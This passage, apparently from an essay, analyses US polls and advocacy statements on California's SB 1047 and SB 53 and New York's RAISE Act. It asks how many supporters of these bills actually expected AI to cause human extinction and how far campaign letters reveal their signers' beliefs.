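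People who like the idea may still prefer that the federal government carry it out. In the Chamber's poll, 51 per cent thought the federal government was the best place to make AI safety policy, and 25 per cent thought the states were. The Chamber's wording probably doesn't fully explain that result, because a national survey in early 2026 found that 52 per cent wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15 per cent wanted the states to, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But when AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, 47 per cent wanted the state to go ahead and 34 per cent still preferred to leave the matter to the federal government.

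### Polls on the RAISE Act and SB 53

Beacon Research surveyed 1,002 registered voters in New York online between 15 and 20 May 2025, about a month before the legislature passed the RAISE Act. In *NEW POLL*, the firm's head, Shelter (2025), reported that 84 per cent supported the bill and 8 per cent opposed it. His article appeared as sponsored content and does not name the client or quote the exact question. It describes the bill much as the Center for AI Safety's poll described SB 1047, with tests before release, reasonable safeguards and an attorney general to hold companies accountable. If voters heard a similar description, 84 per cent support is about what one would expect.

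Support was 90 per cent among white voters, 97 per cent among black voters and 79 per cent among Hispanic voters. For total support to be 84 per cent, support among everyone else would have to have been far lower, perhaps around half. It may have been that low, or there may be a mistake in the figures.

Shelter also reports that 60 per cent of voters believed the RAISE Act would make families safer. So at least 24 per cent of those surveyed, more than a quarter of the bill's supporters, backed it without saying it would make families safer. Some of them may have thought that regulating AI companies sounded sensible. Respondents were also judging the original bill, not the weaker law New York ended up with.

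Nobody seems to have published a poll on SB 53 itself. The nearest thing is a YouGov survey of 1,601 Californians from June and July 2025 for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank whose scholars had contributed to the expert report behind the bill. It asked about ideas that resemble the bill's three main parts:

| Proposal | Support | Closest part of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Require AI companies to test their most advanced systems and give a detailed plan for preventing harm | 77% | Published safety frameworks |
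| Protect whistleblowers at technology companies who report illegal uses of AI | 79% | Protection for employees who report catastrophic risks |
| Create a public computing cluster for AI research | 45% | CalCompute |

The first two are as popular as anything in the SB 1047 polls, and the survey's sponsor was not campaigning for a particular bill. But the questions match SB 53 only loosely, since the whistleblower question covers any illegal use of AI and SB 53 is mostly about catastrophic risk.

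Many Californians may have wanted a stronger law than SB 53. In AIPI's early August 2024 poll, 69 per cent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before harm occurred, while 17 per cent preferred to hold companies liable afterwards, which is how AIPI described Anthropic's alternative.

### How many people worry about extinction?

Pollsters have mainly asked Americans either whether they are concerned about extinction from AI or whether they think it is likely. Someone can be concerned about an outcome that they think has a 2 per cent chance of happening, but only people who think extinction is likely could be doomers in the strict sense.

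YouGov has the longest series of polls on concern about AI. In 2023 it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent were somewhat concerned, but more people were concerned about at least four other possible causes of extinction. MarketingProfs reported that the total had fallen from 46 to 36 per cent by the end of November 2024, two months after the SB 1047 veto. It was 49 per cent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Concern rose again after March 2025, according to YouGov (2025), so it was probably higher while legislators were debating SB 53 and the RAISE Act than during the fight over SB 1047.

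Liberals and conservatives have also begun to differ in how concerned they are. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from 2026, gives figures of 61 and 44 per cent.

The highest figure comes from the end of September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. This is weak evidence of what people believed when the three bills were before legislators, because the poll followed the attack on Hugging Face and warnings from a current and a former Anthropic researcher that AI might kill everyone. It is also easier to be concerned about a "potential threat" than about "the end of the human race".

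### How many people think it is likely?

Results vary even more among surveys that ask about likelihood. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 63 per cent thought AI would probably advance beyond human control. Eight months later the magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters, and 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

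Public opinion probably didn't become that much calmer in the months between the two polls, especially in 2026. One poll sampled all adults and the other sampled registered voters. Respondents may also have read "destroy humanity" as something vaguer than extinction, such as the ruin of ordinary human life.

A third kind of question is about the size of the risk. In mid-September 2026, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Common Dreams described this as fear in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), while The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) was closer to the question. A moderate risk could mean one chance in ten, which is about Hinton's estimate and well short of likely.

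| Survey | Date | What people said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | Concerned that it will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov | November–December 2024 | Concerned that it will end the human race | 36% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | Likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Likely to cause human extinction | 27% |
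| Public First for Politico | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |

Taken literally, these answers would make between a quarter and a half of Americans doomers. That would be remarkable, given that the typical AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent. It would also mean that expecting the end of humanity is a fairly common opinion in the United States, rather than one that distinguishes a small movement.

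There is good reason not to take the answers literally. In October 2025, more people told YouGov that AI would probably destroy humanity than had said in late 2024 that they were concerned about that happening. Concern rose in between, but it would be strange for many people to expect everyone to die without being concerned.

The Argument's poll shows the same thing within a single group of voters. Six per cent ranked AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-five per cent thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, and about 2 per cent thought it likely and did. Some of that 25 per cent may feel that their vote can't affect AI but might affect their rent. Many probably chose "likely" in a couple of seconds to express unease about AI. Dan Hendrycks held a different kind of belief from most of these respondents, because his much higher estimate came from years of work on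 the subject.

### What worries people more than extinction

Fewer Americans worry about extinction than about more familiar problems. When YouGov asked in 2026 about the effects of technology in general, 41 per cent were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84 per cent were concerned about misinformation, 83 per cent about personal privacy and 79 per cent about children's development. In June and July 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI specifically, though not about extinction. Sixty-nine per cent of adults expected AI to harm privacy over the next ten years, 61 per cent expected it to harm children's safety online, 58 per cent jobs and 51 per cent the accuracy of news.

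A CBS News poll that September also found concern about jobs and optimism about scientific advances. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

For Californians, the Carnegie Endowment's survey has the most detail. It offered a list of risks and asked which ones worried people most:

| Risk from AI | Californians who cited it, June–July 2025 |
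|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 72% |
| Spam or fraud | 65% |
| Misinformation or manipulation | 64% |
| Cybersecurity harms | 61% |
| Loss of human control of AI | 56% |
| Job losses | 49% |
| Bias or discrimination | 48% |
| Chemical, biological or radiological weapons | 38% |
| Climate and environmental effects | 35% |

Loss of control ranks above jobs, and weapons come near the bottom. SB 1047's sponsors had the opposite emphasis when they argued for the bill. They talked constantly about biological weapons and hardly at all about AI that people can't stop. They may have misjudged which danger voters would find more believable. But "loss of human control" can also mean something much milder than a level 2 catastrophe, and some respondents may well have ticked it with everyday frustrations like automated phone menus in mind.

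The published results of the RAISE poll include nothing about New Yorkers' views on extinction, so national surveys are the best guide.

In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, news headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published the experiments in 2025. Other headlines in the experiments described AI's immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Whichever headlines they saw, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. These results count against the argument, made by some critics of AI safety campaigns, that talk of extinction distracts people from existing harms such as bias. If that argument were right, groups like the National Organization for Women would have worked against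 their own cause by joining the coalition for SB 1047.

Public concern about catastrophic risk doesn't seem to compete with concern about harms like deepfakes. But these experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines, so they don't show whether a legislature that spends a year on catastrophic risk has less time for deepfakes.

### How many supporters can have been worried about extinction?

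None of the published polls on the three bills reports what supporters believed about extinction. But separate figures for how many people support the bills and how many are worried limit how much the two groups can overlap.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 people support a bill and 40 worry about extinction. Then between a quarter and half of the supporters worry. The share is half if all 40 worriers support the bill, and a quarter if all 20 people who don't support the bill are worriers. In general, if S per cent support a bill and W per cent worry, the percentage of people who do both is at most the smaller of S and W, and at least S + W − 100, or zero if that is negative. Dividing these bounds by S gives the range for the share of supporters who worry.

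The best figures for SB 1047 come from two national YouGov surveys. In September 2024, 78 per cent of respondents supported the bill, and that winter 36 per cent were concerned about extinction. People who were concerned can therefore have made up at most 46 per cent of supporters. At least 42 of the 78 points of support must have come from the 64 per cent who were not particularly concerned, which means that about two-thirds of that group liked the description of the bill.

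| Support | Belief | Share of supporters who hold the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Example: 80% | Worried: 40% | 25–50% |
| SB 1047, national poll: 78% | Concerned, late 2024: 36% | 18–46% |
| SB 1047, question written with Ball: 62% | Concerned, late 2024: 36% | 0–58% |
| RAISE Act: 84% | Likely, October 2025: 53% | 44–63% |
| RAISE Act: 84% | Likely, May–June 2026: 27% | 13–32% |
| Independent safety standards: 86% | Concerned, September 2026: 73% | 69–85% |

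The true shares are probably nearer the top of each range, because people who worry about extinction have an extra reason to want regulation. The limits also depend on the accuracy of the polls. If support for SB 1047 was actually 75 per cent and concern was 39 per cent, both within the usual margins of error, just over half of supporters could have been concerned. If support was 28 per cent, as the Chamber's poll found, every supporter could have been concerned. The RAISE rows also combine a poll of New Yorkers with national surveys taken months later.

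The last row doesn't have that problem, because Quinnipiac asked the same people both questions. Its result favours the critics. By September 2026, at least 69 per cent of Americans who wanted independent safety standards for AI companies were also concerned about human survival. Being concerned is much weaker than expecting extinction, however, and Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said respondents were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others".

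In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026, 68 per cent of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but only 39 per cent expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next ten years to be negative. By the same method, at least 42 per cent of those who thought the government had done too little did not expect a negative overall effect, and so did not expect AI to destroy the country within ten years.

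Distrust of AI companies is a more common reason to want rules than the expectation of catastrophe, and people can hold the first view without the second. In the Center for AI Safety's poll, 66 per cent of Californian voters did not trust AI companies to pay enough attention to safety, while 25 per cent did.

One poll asked the same people about SB 1047 and AI in general. The Latino Community Foundation, which backed the bill, surveyed 902 Latino voters in California in 2024. Economic Security Project Action reports that 75 per cent supported SB 1047. Governing's *What Do California Latinos Think About AI?* adds that 56 per cent called AI "just a new tool", like other helpful advances, while 44 per cent thought it was a bad idea that would cost jobs. So at least 31 per cent of these voters, about two in five of the bill's supporters, both supported it and considered AI just a new tool. In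 a statement from the Latino Community Foundation (2024), Gary Segura, who led the research, described the voters as "not alarmist" about AI but overwhelmingly in favour of reasonable regulation.

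## Can a statement of support show what its signers believe?

Pollsters can ask voters what they think, but most of the evidence about what the organisations and public figures who backed these bills believed comes from letters written to persuade a legislator or governor. Nobody seems to have asked the signers privately what they expected from AI.

Two MIT students asked signers of an earlier letter what they believed. That letter, published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and described a race to build machines that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the students emailed 143 early signers, that 37 replied, and that a large majority of those 37 did not envision the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned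 about.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter although he "disagreed with almost every line". Another signer hadn't read all of it. James Koppel, by contrast, was extremely worried about existential risk, and thought that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build powerful AI.

The sample is small, its members chose to reply, and a call for a pause differs from a state bill. But this is the closest anyone has come to a direct test, and it suggests that a letter can express much more alarm than its signers feel. The four professors' letter on SB 1047, by contrast, is much milder than the views of three of them.

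### Milder words for lawmakers

Several supporters spoke more gravely elsewhere than they did about the bills:

| Speaker | About a bill | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Statement on SB 1047: level 0 | BBC radio, 2024: level 3 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Letter to Newsom on SB 1047: level 1 | New York Times, 2024: level 3 |
| Sneha Revanur | Opinion piece on SB 1047: level 1 | *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*: level 2 or 3 |
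| Future of Life Institute | Statement on SB 53: level 0 | Pause letter, 2023: level 2 |

The Future of Life Institute took a very different tone when Newsom signed SB 53. Its head of US policy welcomed "basic protections" like those that already apply to medicines, aircraft and "your local sandwich shop" (*Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*).

These speakers chose an argument to suit the occasion, which is a lesser fault than concealment. None of them kept their more serious fear secret. Hinton described his on national radio, and any legislator's assistant could have found it in minutes.

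When the Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement on extinction risk, its staff wrote that it can be "difficult to voice concerns about some of advanced AI's most severe risks" and that they wanted to make it easier (Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*). A year later, the center's lobbying arm was co-sponsoring SB 1047. The campaign for the bill gave the public a sample tweet, a phone script and a message for Newsom, all of which called for AI safety without mentioning a catastrophe.

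Other audiences heard SB 1047 described differently. *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, posted on the EA Forum in the summer of 2024, told readers that the bill would "decrease existential risk". In *Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's Precision-Guided Podcast, the host introduced it to students of security as a bill about "national security and public safety risks". His guests, Thomas Woodside and Sunny Gandhi, had both worked on the bill. The forum post shows which argument a supporter expected to persuade effective altruists. Its writer may have had no connection with the sponsors, so the two descriptions don't prove that the same people changed their argument to suit the audience.

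Nathan Calvin is a less clear case. In August 2024, he spoke to KQED about hackers and biological weapons. In an interview that month with 80,000 Hours, whose podcast is aligned with effective altruism, he also mentioned the danger of AI systems "autonomously causing different types of havoc and evading human control", which is close to level 2.

But he also told this audience that people could support the bill even if they thought the risk was low. He compared supporting it to insuring a house against fire, and said that anyone who was extremely confident about whether and when these dangers would arrive wasn't engaging with the question seriously enough. Because the audience was sympathetic, he had a good opportunity to say that disaster was likely, if he privately thought so.

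### The argument over mentioning extinction

Some advocates have discussed this choice in public. In *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) recalls advising friends who were drafting SB 1047 to be much more explicit that AI could cause extinction. One friend took the bill's fate as proof that Soares was wrong, reasoning that SB 1047 had been slightly too controversial and that a more watered-down version might have become law.

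Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noted that the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance described AI regulation as helping China or entrenching large companies, and he concluded that the real message had never reached them. He asked why people who truly believed that everyone was going to die would propose a bill about annual reports. He thought politicians could sense that something was "fishy".

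By Soares's account, the friend objected that talk of extinction was bad politics, and apparently didn't object that it was false. That is fairly good evidence that at least one person who helped write the bill was more worried than its text suggests. But it is one side's memory of a private argument. Soares was promoting a book about extinction when he wrote the post, and he admitted in the discussion below it that hindsight might have affected his memory of the advice.

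He also describes a dinner with an elected official, at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their strongest warning was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps in as little as three years. So politicians can understate their fears too, and some legislators who voted for these bills may have done so.

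In the same discussion, a reader who had helped write a report on AI, mostly in 2023, remembered strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction". Even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) met resistance.

A critic can therefore reasonably treat a mild letter (level 0 or 1) from an AI safety group as weak evidence about its staff's worst fears. But it would be a mistake to treat mildness as a sign of hidden fear in everyone, because then no statement could count against the label. Critics can cite graver statements by Hinton or Kokotajlo, but they usually have only suspicion when it comes to the Iron Workers or a parents' group.

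### Who wrote the letters?

A statement can also say more than its signers believe when someone else wrote it. According to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, Future of Life Institute staff wrote the pause letter after consulting experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signers took no part in developing it. This helps explain how Vardi could sign a text he mostly disagreed with.

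The campaign for SB 1047 offered draft scripts to social media creators but gave no template to people writing letters to Newsom. *Join the SB 1047 coalition* said letters "are best if they are unique to each person" and only suggested topics, such as why California should lead on AI safety or "why you believe risks are real".

Organisations could add their names to a ready-made letter by filling in an online form. The organisers told them that this would help show policymakers that "a broad range of industries" supported the bill. Readers of the EA Forum could get email templates and were told that the whole job would take no more than five minutes.

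A letter someone wrote from scratch is much better evidence of their beliefs than a copied email or a filled-in form, because they at least chose which danger to mention. The email or form shows support for the bill, and perhaps little else.

One of the signers wrote the artists' letter, according to a person in contact with the celebrities, and Lovely took this as a sign of genuine enthusiasm. Encode Justice helped coordinate the letter, so the sponsors seem to have helped gather the names. The letter is good evidence of what its author wanted to tell Newsom, but weaker evidence about the more than 100 other people who signed, especially as the author borrowed the specific warning from AI company employees.

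Organisers can also word a statement so that people with different beliefs can sign it. Soares complained about the phrase "address emerging risks" in the AI company employees' statement of July 2026. He suspected that readers would think of AI models hacking other companies, while signers could privately mean machines that crush humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but thought this was the right choice.

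A statement written to attract as many signers as possible will tend to stay close to what the less worried signers can accept, so it will understate the fears of the rest. The pause letter instead exaggerated the fears of some signers, because a worried organisation wrote it first and then looked for signatures. The letters on the three state bills were mostly written to attract many signers, so they probably understate the fears of AI safety groups more often than they exaggerate those of everyone else.

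### A small movement and a broad front

Dean Ball set out the critics' view of the coalition in *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024), published the day after Newsom vetoed the bill. He wrote that Encode Justice had "recruited" more than 100 members of the actors' union. He thought that these actors knew little about catastrophic risk and would support anything that "hurts AI", and that some of them dismissed the risk altogether.

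Ball quoted Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who had asked whether people concerned about existential risk should now join a "popular front" for a bill that would combine SB 1047's rules with rules on disinformation and the concerns of unions and actors. Ball called this an "unholy alliance". He considered the AI safety movement broadly pro-science and optimistic about technology, and he worried that it might become one more part of a movement against AI.

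He was right that the sponsors recruited allies, but almost everyone who wants to pass or stop a law does the same. Opponents asked Newsom for a veto in an *Open Letter*, which they presented as a call for higher standards in AI safety law and circulated with its own sign-up form. Fortune (2024) reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published another, arguing that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development". It would be unfair to assume that the veto letter's signers had no reasons of their own, and equally unfair to assume it of the actors, the parents and the National Organization for Women, who had already campaigned on deepfakes and social media.

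If Ball is right that the actors dismissed catastrophe, they weren't doomers. One of his readers commented that "there are not really that many doomers", and that many more people disliked technology or capitalism or worked in an industry that AI threatened. Wiblin made a similar assumption in his question when he listed the unions' and actors' concerns separately from existential risk. A critic could still call the organisers doomers and say the other supporters gave them cover, but the label would then apply to only a small minority of the bill's supporters.

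Ball was guessing at people's beliefs too. Adam Conover, who mocked talk of a robot uprising, fits Ball's account, but Ball offered no evidence about the other hundred signers.

The coalition behind SB 53 did grow in roughly the direction Wiblin feared, with many more children's and privacy groups. But the bill contains no rules on disinformation, deepfakes or actors' likenesses, so its new supporters didn't get the sort of law he had described.

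### Opponents who warned of catastrophe

Talk of catastrophe did not reliably distinguish the bills' supporters from their opponents. Some opponents avoided it, such as the coalition that called the harms in SB 1047 "theoretical", but Newsom did not. In his message vetoing the bill, he accepted that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said he disagreed with people "who say there's no problem here to solve". Lovely reports that earlier that month, at a technology conference, Newsom had spoken of a responsibility to deal with "more extreme concerns that I think many of us have".

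A year later, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association used similar language in a letter opposing SB 53 unless Wiener amended it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted much of the letter. The three business groups complained that the bill concentrated on developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue and left out others whose models "pose risks of catastrophic harm". They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build powerful models, and wrote of "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". In the poll the Chamber commissioned on SB 1047 in 2024, the question did not mention any danger.

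These opponents may not have meant every word either. Newsom was rejecting a bill that had polled well, so he had good reason to sound concerned. The business groups were looking for weaknesses in SB 53, and in the same letter they asked for at least 60 days to correct any violation and called quarterly reports to the state unnecessary. People who were very afraid of a catastrophe would probably have asked for something else. But anyone who discounts the Chamber's warning for this reason should discount the actors' warning too.

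Taken at face value, their statements put the Chamber at level 1, like Newsom, and Economic Security California Action at level 0. So a definition of "doomer" wide enough to include Newsom would also include the Chamber, California's best-known business lobby, but not Economic Security California Action, which helped write the bills.

The two sides disagreed more consistently about policy. They argued over whether California should wait for more evidence, which companies should have to comply and how heavy the penalties should be. Some opponents were sceptical of the risk, including Yann LeCun, who, according to Calvin, called much of it science fiction. But their scepticism set them apart from Newsom as well as Wiener. Only the strict sense of "doomer" identifies a particular group, and it depends on a probability that letters about bills rarely include.

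Calvin thought many opponents cared less about the details of SB 1047 than about what might come next. He said they saw the bill as a first step towards shutting down AI development. This would explain why a modest bill met such fierce resistance, and why its opponents were so interested in what its supporters privately believed.

### Better ways to find out

An anonymous survey of signers would be the most direct method, and it needn't cost much. Struckman and Kupiec used a short online form to ask people how well the pause letter reflected their own thoughts, on a scale from 1 to 5. A survey about these bills could ask the same thing, and also how likely the signer thinks human extinction from AI is and whether they would still have supported the bill if they had thought the chance was zero.

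Unions and other membership groups could hold votes on whether to support a bill. None of the unions that backed these bills seems to have polled its members on them, so their endorsements mainly reflect the views of a few officers. A vote would show only whether members supported the bill, so a union would also have to ask for their reasons to learn what they believed.

Records of internal debates would help show what the sponsors believed. Emails or meeting notes from the drafting of SB 1047 could show whether Soares's friend was typical, and which dangers people discussed when they weren't trying to persuade a legislator. Public discussion among people worried about extinction is less useful than one might expect. In a comment under *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a reader regretted that political fights had taken over so much of the debate and wished more people would discuss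 what the bill would do about existential risk.

Until someone produces such records, the best evidence is what people said outside the campaign, preferably before there was a bill to promote. Hendrycks gave his estimate of over 80 per cent in 2023, well before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so he can't have tailored it to help the bill. But most people who have made such statements are scientists, executives or professional advocates. Someone would have to ask the parents, actors and union officers what they believed.
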